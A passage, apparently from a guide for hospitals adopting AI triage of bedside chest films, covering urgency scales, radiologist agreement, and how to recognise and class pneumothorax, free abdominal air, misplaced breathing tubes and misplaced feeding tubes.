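If missing the finding is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the hospital should send the alert whenever p, the probability that the finding is present, is above 1/21, or about 5%. The harm of a false alarm, F, depends on what the message makes people do. A false alert that sends a doctor back to look at the film takes a minute or two and some patience. The same false finding in a signed report may lead to an unnecessary chest drain. A hospital can therefore reasonably send an alert about a possible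 tension pneumothorax at a probability far too low to justify including it in the report.

### How often people agree on the class

Visser and colleagues had two radiologists at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam sort the same 1,000 radiology reports into the American College's three categories, or into a fourth for reports with nothing that needed special communication. The radiologists agreed on 81% of reports, with a moderate kappa of 0.616. Most of the agreement came from the fourth category. In each of the other three, they agreed on a little under half of the reports that at least one of them had put there (12 of 26 in category 1, 74 of 166 in category 2, and 110 of 248 in category 3).

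One of the radiologists put 13 reports in category 1, and the other put 25. After discussing their differences, they settled on 23, so the first radiologist had initially put at least ten of these in a less urgent category. Before that discussion, they had still agreed on whether a report was category 1 for 98.6% of reports. That figure is accurate, but it is high because nearly all reports are obviously not category 1.

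The Rotterdam radiologists sorted written reports, so they could not disagree about what the images showed. Agreement on bedside films could well be worse. Only five of the 23 category 1 reports were X-rays, too few for firm conclusions about chest films. In 40 cases the radiologists were two categories apart, and in 26 of those they disagreed about whether the finding was already known, because they could not see earlier reports. Software that analyzes one film at a time will have the same difficulty. McCoubrie cites the study as evidence that the categories are ambiguous, but pairs its 19% disagreement with a kappa of about 0.7, which measures agreement on the easier question of whether a report needed special communication at all.

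There is less evidence on the intensive-care scale itself. Each film had three possible reports, so any two of Tian and colleagues' radiologists would have graded the same report on only about 20 of the 60 films. Huang and colleagues compared those overlapping grades and found that an AI grader came closer to a radiologist's grade than a second radiologist did. They point out that the comparison is unfair because the AI grader could see the radiologist's corrected report. The second radiologist had to find the errors before grading them, so the two radiologists' grades could differ because they read the film differently as well as because they disagreed about the urgency class. Tian and colleagues think radiologists' opinions need better alignment.

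People can also agree on which findings are worse while drawing the lines between classes in different places. In *LEAVS* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), five people labeled findings in abdominal CT reports, using the American College's definitions plus a level for findings that need no action. Individual labelers put between 35% and 82% of findings at that lowest level, and between 0.3% and 4.1% in the highest class. Each person labeled a different, overlapping set of reports, which may explain some of the gap. A language model put 15.6% of findings in the highest class on the same task. GPT-4o in the ReXTrust study seems to have leaned toward lower urgency instead. A clinician who checked a sample of its labels moved 8 of the 30 findings in its lower tiers up, and none of the 30 in its upper tiers down. A hospital that uses a language model to assign classes has to measure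 whether the model leans toward higher or lower urgency on local reports.

Most disagreements in these studies are one class apart, but they can still be serious. Baharoon and colleagues report that their AI grader chose the same class as each of three radiologists for 75–82% of errors that both had found, and that most of the remaining grades were one class away. A tension pneumothorax placed one class too low, in urgent, may wait for hours behind the pneumonias, and nobody phones the ward about it. Downgrading a pneumonia from urgent to actionable non-urgent is also a bad mistake in intensive care, but the ward has several chances to notice it from the patient's fever, blood tests and next film.

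Classing an actionable non-urgent finding as not actionable is a different kind of error, because the harm is slow and nobody may ever catch it. Fierce Healthcare's *IT's role varied in delivering actionable imaging findings* notes, in its summary of the American College of Radiology's categories, that category 3 findings are the most likely to "fall through the cracks". Unweighted kappa counts all these disagreements equally, so a hospital should ask for the full table of who chose which class and look first at the row and column for emergent findings.

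### Writing a scale for one hospital

A usable urgency scale gives each class a time limit, an action and a recipient. The American College's work group advises vendors to let hospitals adapt their systems to local needs, so a hospital should expect to write its own scale before buying a system.

1. Start from the action. Ask intensive-care doctors and radiologists together what somebody on the ward would do about each finding, and how long the patient can wait for it. Findings with the same answer belong in the same class.

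2. Set the time limit and decide when the clock starts. The Joint Commission counts from when the result is available, and the UAB Department of Radiology from when the radiologist discovers the finding. If "available" means that somebody has read the film, a hospital could meet both rules with a tension pneumothorax that lay unread all night. For AI triage the clock should start at the exposure and stop when a clinician confirms the message, because a faster reading list would otherwise not show up in the figures.

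3. Name the recipient by role, with a substitute. The doctor who ordered the film may have gone home. UAMS's *Communication of Critical Imaging Results* (2023), the policy of a university hospital in Arkansas, lets the radiologist tell a stand-in. If the stand-in is not a doctor, that person writes the result down and reads it back. The American College of Radiology also accepts electronic messages, as long as the system shows that somebody received and acknowledged them.

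4. Write the conditions into the list. UAMS lists a pneumothorax only "if unsuspected or under tension", and free air in the abdomen only when the patient has not just had an operation there. Keep the emergent list short. NORCAL Group warns that staff struggle to follow a long and detailed list, and McCoubrie that clinicians start to ignore alerts when there are too many. Radiologists should still be free to phone about something that is not on it.

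5. Try the scale out. Have at least two radiologists and two intensive-care doctors sort the same local films without consulting one another, then rewrite the wording wherever they split between emergent and urgent. A random sample will not do. If 20 films in 1,000 are emergent, a sample of 100 will contain about two, so add films with known emergent findings.

6. Match each vendor's labels to the local classes by their definitions and examples, and ignore the names.

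A first draft might look like the table below. The times are illustrative and follow the work group's minutes, hours and days.

| Class | Limit from exposure | Action | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 15 minutes | Phone call or visit; a doctor goes to the bedside to drain the chest, move the tube or call a surgeon | Senior doctor on the unit that shift, or the nurse in charge if the doctor does not answer |
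| Urgent | 4 hours | Message that the recipient has to acknowledge; the doctor reviews the treatment | Doctor looking after the patient that shift |
| Actionable non-urgent | Before the patient leaves the unit | Entry in the transfer summary, with the follow-up test and its date | Team taking over the patient's care |
| Not actionable | None | Routine report | Nobody in particular |

The 15-minute limit is realistic only if a person or software checks every film as it arrives. Where no radiologist reads films at night, either the bedside doctor or software that alerts the ward has to do this, and the policy should specify which.

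## Air outside the lungs: pneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum

The limit for emergent findings has to be as short as 15 minutes mainly because tension pneumothorax can stop a ventilated patient's heart within minutes of the first signs. Free air in the abdomen is also emergent, but it is usually treated with surgery, and the delays that matter are measured in hours. Both appear on a bedside film as extra darkness in places a reader may not look, and both have harmless look-alikes.

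### From a leak to a cardiac arrest

A lung stays open because the pressure in the thin space around it, the pleural space, is slightly lower than the pressure inside it. When the lung's surface tears, air enters the space and the lung shrinks away from the chest wall. If the pressure does not build up, doctors call this a simple pneumothorax. It becomes a tension pneumothorax when the torn tissue works as a valve that lets air out of the lung but not back in. Sakai, Hiyama and colleagues (2020), in *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit*, describe what follows:

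1. Each breath adds air to the pleural space, and the pressure there rises.
2. The lung on that side collapses. Blood still flows through it but picks up little oxygen.
3. The pressure pushes the heart and large vessels toward the other side and hinders the return of blood to the heart.
4. The heart has less blood to pump, and blood pressure falls.
5. If nobody lets the air out, the heart stops.

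Much of this account comes from experiments on dogs, as Roberts, Leigh-Smith and colleagues (2014) point out in *Clinical manifestations of tension pneumothorax*. Dogs are a doubtful model because the partition between their lungs is much more flexible than a human's. Lightly sedated goats and sheep, which resemble humans better in this respect, maintained their blood pressure until shortly before they died from lack of oxygen. They compensated by breathing harder, which drew blood back into the chest, and by increasing their heart rate. Anesthetized pigs on a ventilator could not compensate in this way. Their blood pressure fell sharply once the trapped air reached about 57% of total lung capacity, and their circulation collapsed at 94%.

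A ventilator forces more air through the tear with every breath and can keep the tear from healing. The patient is usually sedated and cannot breathe harder to compensate.

Human cases fit the animal results. *Clinical Presentation of Patients With Tension Pneumothorax* (2015) compared 97 published cases in patients on assisted ventilation with 86 in patients breathing unaided. The odds of low blood pressure were 12.6 times as high in the ventilated group, and the odds of cardiac arrest were 17.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 78.4). Of the ventilated patients who developed low blood pressure or cardiac arrest, 70.4% did so within minutes of the first signs.

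Pneumothorax in ventilated patients may typically progress more slowly than in published cases, because doctors are more likely to publish dramatic ones. *Position-Dependent Symptoms of Pneumothorax During Mechanical Ventilation* describes a patient whose doctors found the pneumothorax only after several hours of ventilation, partly because they expected a pneumothorax in a ventilated patient to get worse quickly.

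### Treatment and the cost of delay

A doctor first lets the air out with a needle or a small cut through the chest wall, then inserts a chest drain, a tube that keeps removing air while the lung heals. Roberts and colleagues cite estimates that 1–3% of adult intensive-care patients develop a tension pneumothorax. In one cohort they cite, the adjusted risk of death was about 38 times as high in ventilated patients who developed one as in those who did not. This figure is probably a ratio of odds. It cannot be a ratio of probabilities, because the risk would then exceed 100% if more than 2.6% of the comparison group died, and the death rate among ventilated patients is far higher than that. Some of the excess must come from how ill these patients already were.

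The evidence on delay itself is thinner. Roberts and colleagues cite a study that linked waiting for a chest film with more deaths among ventilated patients. *Risk factors for the misdiagnosis of pneumothorax in the intensive care unit* (1991) covered 464 admissions to a military hospital's medical unit over one year. Twenty-eight patients developed a pneumothorax, and doctors initially misdiagnosed nine of them. Three of the nine had a tension pneumothorax, compared with one of the 19 diagnosed correctly at first. With only four tension cases, the difference could be chance, and a pneumothorax already under tension may also be harder to recognize. A trial that delayed treatment would be unethical, so better evidence is unlikely.

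### Where the air goes in a patient lying down

Sakai and colleagues cite a study of upright films in which 62 of 73 pneumothoraces (85%) appeared at the top and side of the chest. Among 68 pneumothoraces in intensive-care patients lying flat, only 13% appeared there, an even smaller share than in the mixed group of flat and half-upright patients described earlier.

| Where the air was | Share | What the film may show |
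|---|---|---|
| At the front, beside the heart | 44% | An unusually sharp edge to the heart or the large veins; a dark oval near the heart |
| Under the lung | 29% | A deep, dark corner between the ribs and diaphragm; a dark upper abdomen; two outlines of the diaphragm |
| At the top and side | 13% | A thin white line with no lung markings beyond it |
| At the back, beside the spine | 13% | A dark triangle beside the spine, usually with a collapsed lower lobe |

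The deep corner is called the *deep sulcus sign*. The sulcus is the narrow angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Air in front of and below the lung pushes the angle open, so it reaches farther down toward the abdomen than on the other side. The edges look sharp because an outline on an X-ray is clearest where dense tissue lies directly against air, and leaked air next to the heart gives more contrast than lung tissue does.

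The white line that marks a pneumothorax is the surface of the lung, visible because there is air on both sides. If pneumonia or fluid has filled the lung, there is no air on the inner side and the line may disappear. In a patient lying flat, air outside the lung reaches the top of the chest only after it has filled the front and base, so a line at the top is a sign of a large pneumothorax, according to Khan and colleagues. A reader who looks only for the line will therefore tend to find these pneumothoraces late.

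The pressure in a tension pneumothorax spreads the ribs on that side, flattens the diaphragm or pushes it downward, and shifts the heart to the other side. Sakai and colleagues give more weight to flattening of the heart border and large veins, because it shows that blood is not getting back to the heart. Severely inflamed lungs can be too stiff to collapse, and Khan and colleagues warn that the heart may not shift if the ventilator keeps some pressure in the lungs between breaths, as it commonly does, so a central heart does not rule out tension.

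### How many pneumothoraces a flat film misses

Intensive-care patients rarely have a CT scan without a particular reason, so the best figures come from emergency and trauma patients.

*Chest ultrasound vs. Radiograph for pneumothorax diagnosis* pooled 15 studies of 3,171 emergency patients, with CT as the reference. Chest films had a sensitivity of 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.4%), compared with 79.4% for ultrasound by emergency staff. Films miss a larger share of pneumothoraces in trauma patients, who are usually X-rayed on their backs. In *Occult Pneumothorax in Blunt Thoracic Trauma*, from a center that gave every patient a chest CT, the film missed 81 of 113 pneumothoraces (71.7%). Earlier studies had reported that 30–68% were missed. The paper suggests that its own figure is higher because other centers relied mainly on abdominal scans, which can miss air higher in the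 chest. *The occult pneumothorax*, a review, reports that up to 76% are missed when trauma teams read the film on the spot.

The review found that the missed and visible pneumothoraces were similar in size and position, so some of the misses must have come from errors in reading the radiographs as well as from the limits of the images.

These miss rates matter when judging a vendor's claims. If radiologists mark only 48% of the pneumothoraces a CT would show, and a classifier finds 90% of those they marked, it has found about 43% of the total. It may also find some that the radiologists missed, but a test scored against their labels would count those as false alarms. Because radiologists miss cases on film, the Amsterdam unit's count of 14 films with unexpected air probably understates the number of patients who had it.

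### Why read the film early if doctors should not wait for it

Most authorities tell doctors to treat a suspected tension pneumothorax before taking a film. Roberts and colleagues say this may be because of reported deaths among patients who waited. If a patient's blood pressure is collapsing and one side of the chest makes no breath sounds, the doctor at the bedside should treat without waiting for a film. AI triage of the reading list can't help that patient, and an alert system would do harm if it led staff to wait for its result.

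For stable patients, RCEMLearning's *Tension Pneumothorax*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, instead recommends an urgent film before needle decompression, because the bedside signs may differ little from those of a simple pneumothorax and inserting a needle without imaging can cause complications. The criteria it cites for going ahead without a film include an oxygen saturation below 92% despite extra oxygen, a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg and a breathing rate below ten breaths a minute. The breathing-rate criterion is of little use in patients whose rate is set by a ventilator.

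An early read is valuable mainly because it can catch a simple pneumothorax before tension develops, while the ward still has time to place a drain calmly, with the right equipment and a senior doctor present. Once pressure has built up in a ventilated patient, there may be only minutes left, which is too short for even a perfect triage system to help if the film has not yet been taken. Some patients are between these two stages, with films that show tension while their blood pressure is still normal. *Tension pneumothorax, is it a really life-threatening condition?* warns that these patients can deteriorate suddenly, and argues for rapid confirmation on a film and immediate treatment even when they seem stable.

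Early reading also finds cases that nobody suspected. In the 1991 series, four factors were more common in patients whom doctors first misdiagnosed: a ventilator, air in an unusual place on the film, an altered mental state, and onset after peak physician staffing hours. All four are common in intensive care. Sedated patients cannot report chest pain, and the physical examination may be normal when a pneumothorax fills less than 15% of one side of the chest (Hsu and Sun, 2014, *Iatrogenic pneumothorax related to mechanical ventilation*).

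A hospital can also predict which films are likely to show a new air leak. Goddard and colleagues cite estimates that 9–11% of patients given chest compressions develop a pneumothorax. At that rate, about half the flags from the classifier in the earlier examples would be correct, compared with one in twenty on routine films.

A patient with a clear film can still develop a pneumothorax later that day. In the case of the slowly developing pneumothorax, the film taken after a line was placed in a neck vein was clear. Hsu and Sun cite studies in which the median time from the start of ventilation to pneumothorax was four days, and in which 7.4–10% of patients who had a pneumothorax later developed a second on the other side.

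### What makes a simple pneumothorax more or less urgent

Mechanical ventilation matters most in judging how urgent a pneumothorax is. Hsu and Sun report that 30–97% of pneumothoraces in ventilated patients come under tension, and recommend a drain for most such patients. The studies behind this wide range date from 1974 to 1985 and probably overstate the risk today, since doctors now ventilate patients more gently and CT finds smaller leaks. In the 1991 series, which included patients not on a ventilator, four of 28 pneumothoraces (14%) were under tension.

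Newer evidence from trauma patients supports the same conclusion. *Position-Dependent Symptoms of Pneumothorax During Mechanical Ventilation* cites a study of ventilated patients whose pneumothorax had been invisible on the film. Doctors treated 72% of them successfully without a drain, but more than a quarter could not be managed that way. The study is a good argument against draining every trace of air on a CT scan, but a weaker one for ignoring a pneumothorax large enough to see on a flat film.

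The size of a pneumothorax is a limited guide to its urgency. Guidelines use a distance of 2 cm between the lung edge and the chest wall to mark a large pneumothorax, and Mandić Paulić and colleagues treat more than 2 cm as grounds for a drain. But the British guideline defines that distance on an upright film. In a patient lying flat, most of the air may be in front of the lung, where it leaves no measurable gap on the film. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites studies that support observing a pneumothorax of up to 35 mm on CT. However, Hsu and Sun note that even a small one can harm a patient with little spare lung capacity.

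Growth of the air collection since the last film is a better warning, because it shows that the leak is still open. But the two films have to be comparable. If the patient was flat yesterday and half upright today, the same air may have moved from the front of the chest to the top and look new.

A chest drain lowers the urgency of a pneumothorax only if it is working. Khan and colleagues describe tubes that stop draining because they lie in the fissure between two lobes, and tubes whose last side hole has slipped outside the chest. A pneumothorax that grows despite a drain means the drain is blocked, misplaced or too small for the leak.

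| Situation | Suggested class |
|---|---|
| Signs of tension, or any pneumothorax with falling blood pressure or oxygen | Emergent |
| New or growing, on a ventilator, with no working drain | Emergent |
| Small and unchanged, on a ventilator, and the team has decided to watch it | Urgent |
| New and small, breathing unaided and stable | Urgent |
| Small and shrinking, with a working drain | Actionable non-urgent |

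The second row differs from the intensive-care scale, which classes only tension pneumothorax as emergent. A four-hour limit is too long for a ventilated patient with an open leak, as the operating-room case showed. Hsu and Sun also say that most ventilated patients with a pneumothorax need a drain immediately, which meets the scale's definition of emergent.

Software can apply part of this table from the film alone, because a breathing tube and a chest drain are both visible. It would miss patients who get pressure ventilation through a mask. It also needs the previous film to judge growth, and a record of what the team has decided.

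### Free air in the abdomen

Pneumoperitoneum usually means a hole in the stomach or bowel. The hole can come from an ulcer, a segment of bowel that has died from lack of blood, or a puncture by an instrument. Stomach acid or bowel bacteria then leak into the abdomen, and infection spreads to the blood. The patient needs a surgeon, and the chance of survival falls the longer the operation is delayed. Sedation hides the pain and rigid abdomen that would normally prompt a call to the surgeon, so the first sign may appear on a chest film taken for another reason.

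On an upright film the air shows as a dark crescent between the diaphragm and the liver. The air takes some minutes to rise, so a film taken as soon as staff sit the patient up can miss it. In a patient lying flat, the air floats to the front of the abdomen and spreads out. The film may then show a vague darkness over the liver, both sides of the bowel wall, or air outlining the middle of the diaphragm where it normally merges with the heart. A chest film covers only the top of the abdomen, and CT can show small bubbles that plain films miss, so a film that shows no free air cannot rule out a perforation. If the patient's condition suggests one, the next step is a CT scan or a surgeon's opinion.

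A pneumothorax under the lung can produce some of the same signs, since it also darkens the upper abdomen. Sakai and colleagues list pneumoperitoneum among the mimics of this type of pneumothorax and suggest checking the central part of the diaphragm, which abdominal air can outline but a pneumothorax does not. Both findings may be emergent, but an alert that names the wrong one could bring someone with a chest drain to a patient who needs an abdominal operation. An alert worded "abnormal air near the diaphragm, check chest and abdomen" is safer than a confident guess.

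Recent surgery is the common harmless cause of free air in the abdomen. The body takes days to absorb the gas left behind, usually longer for room air from an open operation than for the carbon dioxide used in keyhole surgery. The amount should shrink from film to film, and air that increases or returns is emergent again. A rule that suppresses the alert in anyone who has had abdominal surgery is dangerous. The child whose small-bowel hole a radiologist caught had earlier had a transplant of several organs, so that rule would have suppressed the alert. A safer rule suppresses it only for a set number of days and compares each film with the last.

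Mechanical ventilation can also cause free abdominal air without a hole in the bowel. Stringfield, Graham and colleagues (1976), in *Pneumoperitoneum*, reported three ventilated adults in whom no perforation could be confirmed by clinical findings, surgery or autopsy. The air had presumably escaped from the lungs and travelled down through the chest. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the film cannot exclude a perforation, so the finding should stay emergent until a doctor has examined the patient.

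### Air in the mediastinum and the portal veins

Air that escapes from the lungs often collects first in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds the heart and windpipe. This condition, pneumomediastinum, appears as thin dark streaks around the heart and large vessels. Sakai and colleagues say that it usually needs only observation, so actionable non-urgent is a reasonable starting class. It becomes emergent if the windpipe or gullet may have torn, for instance after a difficult intubation, or if, in rare cases, the air compresses the heart. In a ventilated patient, it is also a reason to check the same film and the next one carefully for a pneumothorax.

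Air in the portal veins, which carry blood from the bowel to the liver, appears as fine dark branches reaching the edge of the liver. It is hard to see on a chest film. It has harmless causes, but in a very sick adult it can mean that part of the bowel is dying, so it belongs in the emergent category until a surgeon or a CT scan rules this out.

### What false alarms can lead to

Skin folds can look like a pneumothorax. They form when the detector behind a bedridden patient pushes loose skin into a ridge, and are most likely in elderly and very thin patients. Sakai and colleagues note that a fold appears as a broad band, whereas the lung surface in a pneumothorax appears as a thin line. Blood vessels also continue beyond a fold, and the fold may extend past the edge of the chest cavity. Bed sheets and clothing can produce similar edges.

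Bullae, large air pockets inside a damaged lung, are more dangerous to misread. They are common in heavy smokers and can look just like a pneumothorax. A drain pushed into one makes a hole that leaks air from the lung into the pleural space, which Hsu and Sun call potentially catastrophic in a ventilated patient. Air between the outer pleura and the ribs can also be mistaken for a pneumothorax and lead to an unnecessary needle insertion.

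Chest drains can also cause bleeding and infection, or injure the lung, liver or spleen. Complication rates depend heavily on the type of drain and on who puts it in. Hsu and Sun cite a review of 62 ventilated patients treated with thin catheters, in which 68.6% of the treatments succeeded and no major complications occurred. With so few patients, the true rate of major complications could still be nearly 5%. Those patients also had a real pneumothorax, which holds the lung away from the needle, whereas the lung lies right behind the ribs in a patient with a false alarm.

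A pneumothorax alert should prompt a check before anyone places a drain. If only one flag in twenty were correct, draining after every flag would mean 19 unnecessary drains for each one needed. At a 5% major complication rate, that would cause about one major complication for every patient helped.

In a stable patient, bedside ultrasound is a good first check, although at the pooled sensitivity it misses one pneumothorax in five. Assuming it also wrongly detects air in 2% of patients without a pneumothorax, a positive scan raises the probability that a flagged patient has one from 5% to about 68%, and a negative scan lowers it to about 1%. A positive scan in a ventilated patient is a reason to call a senior doctor with a drain. After a negative scan, the team can wait for the radiologist or repeat the film.

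## Misplaced breathing tubes, feeding tubes and lines

Chest drains, breathing tubes and lines into large veins can cause emergencies if the tip is in the wrong place. They are usually easier to see on a bedside film than an air leak, because manufacturers build in a strip that shows up on X-rays. It is harder to judge how much a wrong position matters. *Evaluation of medical devices in thoracic radiograms in intensive care unit* (Moreira, Afonso and colleagues, 2016) examined 568 films from a Portuguese unit, of which 84.5% showed a central line, 73.6% a breathing tube and 57.6% a tube to the stomach. Software that checks devices will therefore have something to measure on most films.

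### How far down the breathing tube should go

An endotracheal tube passes between the vocal cords into the windpipe, where an inflatable cuff seals it. The usual target is for the tip to sit about 5 cm above the carina when the head is in a neutral position. Khan and colleagues give 2 cm as the minimum safe distance.

The margin allows for neck movement. Staff fix the tube at the mouth, so its tip moves down when the chin drops and up when the head tilts back, by as much as 2 cm each way. A tip 5 cm above the carina can therefore end up 3 to 7 cm above it, and a tip at 2 cm can touch the carina when the chin drops.

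A breathing tube's tip moves with the patient's head, and a film captures only one head position. If the tip is 3 cm above the carina on a film taken with the head tilted right back, it would be about 1 cm above with the head neutral. With the chin down, it would be about 1 cm inside a main bronchus, one of the two airways that branch off at the carina. Software that measures 3 cm and reports a safe position would be wrong. The tip's position can also differ by 4 cm between two films of an untouched tube, so software may report that the tube has moved since yesterday when only the patient's head position has changed.

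The carina is often hard to see on a bedside film. When it is, Moreira and colleagues accept a tube tip level with the inner ends of the collarbones. Khan and colleagues suggest finding the carina on an earlier film, or estimating its position by drawing a line down through the middle of the aortic arch at 45 degrees to the midline and marking where the two cross. Few doctors draw this line, but a program that has already outlined the arch could do it easily. Khan and colleagues also count a tip level with the gap between the fourth and fifth thoracic vertebrae as correct, but they place the carina at that same level, so this rule would accept a tube with no margin above the carina. A hospital should ask a vendor whether its software measures from the carina, and what the software reports when it cannot find the carina.

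### Why "malpositioned" is not one class

A breathing tube that goes too deep usually enters the right main bronchus, which runs more steeply than the left, and the left lung collapses. If the tube goes deeper still, it passes the branch to the right upper lobe, and that lobe can collapse too. Each breath then goes into a smaller volume of lung and may overinflate it enough to cause a pneumothorax.

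A breathing tube that sits too high can injure the larynx or slip out into the throat or the esophagus (the gullet). If it slips out, air from the ventilator swells the stomach and can push its contents up into the lungs. A high tube may work well until someone turns the patient.

Many scales and products use "malpositioned" for all of these positions and for a tip 1.8 cm from the carina in a stable patient. The intensive-care scale separates badly misplaced tubes (emergent) from slightly misplaced ones (urgent) but gives no distances. *Artificial intelligence in the detection of non-biological materials* (Eibschutz, Lu and colleagues, 2024) treats a tip less than 1 cm from the carina as critical, and one of the studies it reviews uses 7 cm as the upper limit. A hospital could combine these figures as follows.

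| Tip position on the film (adult, head neutral) | Suggested class | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the tube is in the esophagus | Emergent | Check exhaled carbon dioxide at once and take the tube out if the trace fails the criteria below |
| In a main bronchus, or less than 1 cm above the carina | Emergent | A doctor goes to the bedside, pulls the tube back and orders a repeat film |
| 1 to 2 cm above the carina | Urgent | Check the head position, then pull the tube back |
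| 2 to 3 cm above | Actionable non-urgent | Check again on the next film |
| 3 to 7 cm above | Not actionable | None |
| More than 7 cm above, but below the vocal cords | Urgent | Check that the tube is secure, then advance it |
| At or above the vocal cords | Emergent | Call somebody who can replace the tube |

The cut-offs are judgment calls, because Moreira and colleagues did not study whether misplaced tubes harmed patients. Any of the wrong positions should count as emergent if the patient's oxygen level is falling.

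A single label would also produce far too many alerts. In the Portuguese audit, 19.9% of breathing tubes were misplaced. At that rate, with a tube on 736 of every 1,000 films, software would flag about 146 films for tube position alone, compared with the 20 emergent films of all kinds in the earlier examples. Daily films would probably show fewer misplaced tubes, because staff correct a bad position once they know about it. AI models also find tips within 1 cm of the carina more reliably than smaller errors.

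### Why a film cannot rule out a tube in the esophagus

The esophagus lies directly behind the windpipe, so a breathing tube in either one can appear in much the same place on a film taken from the front. Poorly filled lungs and a lot of gas in the stomach suggest that the tube is in the esophagus, but these signs are easy to miss and have other causes. A film also takes too long, because the lungs are getting no oxygen from the ventilator and the patient can suffer brain damage or die before anyone has taken and read it.

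Carbon dioxide gives the answer within a few breaths, because the lungs release it each time the patient breathes out and the stomach has no steady supply. A monitor called a capnograph draws the level in the tube as a wave. The current guidance comes from Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, in *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation*, a 2022 consensus of seven airway societies. It requires "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide", which means that all four of these conditions hold:

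1. The level rises as the patient breathes out and falls as the patient breathes in.
2. The height of the wave stays the same or grows over at least seven breaths.
3. The peak is more than 1 kPa (7.5 mmHg) above the baseline.
4. The reading makes sense for this patient's condition.

The seven breaths matter because the stomach can contain some carbon dioxide, for instance from fizzy drinks or from air that a face mask pushed into it. This carbon dioxide usually fades over a few breaths.

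If the trace fails any condition and no obvious fault, such as a disconnected sensor, can be fixed at once, the default is to take the tube out and ventilate the patient through a mask or a device that sits above the larynx. A team that has good reason to think removal is dangerous must immediately rule out the esophagus by another method, starting with a second look at the vocal cords. Chrimes and colleagues also accept a flexible camera passed down the tube, ultrasound by a trained operator, or a device that tests whether air can be sucked back through the tube. They reject chest films and listening to the chest for this purpose. In every unrecognized case they reviewed where somebody had listened, that person reported hearing breath sounds.

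Doctors put the tube in the esophagus in about 1 in 18 emergency intubations of critically ill patients, and nearly always notice. A British national audit collected nine cases in which doctors did not notice the mistake promptly, including four in intensive care. Six of the nine patients died and one suffered brain damage. Chrimes and colleagues estimate that such unnoticed mistakes cause severe harm in about 1 in 15,000 intensive-care intubations, with wide uncertainty. *Airway management in critically ill patients* cites a study across 29 countries in which staff used a capnograph wave to confirm only 25% of critical-care intubations.

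British anesthetists used to teach this rule as "no trace, wrong place". The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Sustained Exhaled CO2* explains that the College retired the slogan because it covered a flat trace but not a weak, fading or odd-looking one. Coroners still write to the College about such deaths, including that of a previously healthy 18-year-old.

Some anesthetists object to removing a breathing tube solely because there is no carbon dioxide trace. El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025), in *In Response*, defend citing a report in which staff removed a correctly placed tube for this reason and the patient died, though they concede that the report gives little detail. Chrimes and colleagues accept that following their rule will mean removing some correctly placed tubes, but expect this to do little harm if the team can ventilate the patient another way. The reported death is a reason to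 take the exception for dangerous removals seriously, but one death described in so little detail does not outweigh the repeated deaths from misplaced tubes that teams left in.

A misplaced tube can also produce a trace. *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement* discusses an experiment in which this happened with the tube's tip outside the windpipe. The experiment recorded only three breaths, so it did not test the seven-breath rule. Chrimes and colleagues acknowledge that a sustained trace does not exclude a tube in a bronchus or above the vocal cords, and a film can help detect both.

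AI software should therefore report the tube's depth, and staff should rely on capnography to confirm that the tube is not in the esophagus. If the software does detect signs of a tube in the esophagus, it should alert staff to check the carbon dioxide trace immediately. A draft report that calls the tube "satisfactory" could reassure a team despite an abnormal trace. A correctly placed tube can also slip out later, for example during chest compressions, and continuous carbon dioxide monitoring will show this long before the next morning's film.

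### Feeding tubes in the lung

A nasogastric tube carries liquid feed and drugs through the nose to the stomach. The tube can enter the windpipe instead, slide past the cuff of the breathing tube and end up in a lower lobe of the lung. This is more likely in unconscious or ventilated patients, who may not cough. If a nurse then starts the feed, the liquid fills the air spaces, and the patient may develop pneumonia or die.

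HSSIB's *Placement of nasogastric tubes*, a 2020 report by England's national patient-safety investigator, describes the case of a 26-year-old cyclist in critical care after a head injury. As staff reduced his sedation, he pulled out his feeding tube. The replacement went into his lungs, but staff tested fluid from it for stomach acid and concluded that it was in his stomach. About 1,450 ml of feed entered his lungs before anyone stopped the feeding.

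When the patient got worse, the unit took a chest film to find out why. The staff who read it were not thinking about the feeding tube and did not notice its position. The investigators call this inattentional blindness, missing something visible because one's attention is elsewhere. Local policy left the reading to critical-care staff, so no radiologist reported the film. Doctors washed the feed out through a flexible camera, and the patient went home two and a half weeks after the accident.

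There is a good argument for running device checks on every film, including those ordered for other reasons, because software that traces each tube does not depend on what the doctor was looking for.

Misread films are the most common cause of these incidents nationally, according to the investigators. They found that staff read the films in different ways, and that even trained staff did not always follow the recommended steps. Some hospital policies asked for a "chest X-ray", which shows less below the diaphragm than a film aimed at the feeding tube. The investigators recommended a national training program with accreditation, but HSSIB closed that recommendation after the body meant to help develop the program merged into NHS England in April 2023.

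English hospitals use four criteria to read these films, and a tube is safe for feeding only if it meets all of them:

- It follows the line of the esophagus and does not curve along a bronchus.
- It crosses the carina, dividing it in two.
- It crosses the diaphragm in the midline.
- Its tip is clearly visible below the diaphragm.

Many bedside chest films end too high to show the tip of a feeding tube. Software needs a separate "tip not shown" output for these films, because reporting the tube as correctly placed could lead staff to start a feed without knowing where the tip is, and reporting it as misplaced would send the ward too many alerts.

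### Never events

Feeding through a tube in the lung is a "never event" in England, a category for serious incidents that national guidance should have prevented. However, investigators found no barrier in the system that stops someone from feeding through a misplaced tube.

| Period | Misplaced gastric tubes | Attributed to a misread film |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 (provisional) | 16 of 403 never events | 8 |
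| April to June 2026 (provisional) | 3 of 93 never events | 2 |

Among the 16 cases in the full year, NHS England (2026) also lists two with misleading acid tests and six in which the report did not clearly describe the checks. NHS England's *Never Events* gives a final count of 32 for 2022/23, twice as many.

The pattern of causes was the same in older figures. Medical Protection, which provides legal cover for doctors, cites 21 deaths and 79 cases of harm between 2005 and March 2011, with misread X-rays causing about half of all incidents and deaths.

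The health service told the investigators that the rate was about one never event in 30,000 placements. The NHS bought at least 967,977 tubes in a year, which at that rate would mean about 32 events, the same as the 2022/23 count. Sixteen events would be a rate of about one in 60,000. Some of the apparent fall may come from incomplete reporting, and NHS England now combines reports from two databases while it reviews the whole category. The counts also leave out misplaced tubes caught before feeding, so they are a poor guide to how often a tube enters the lung.

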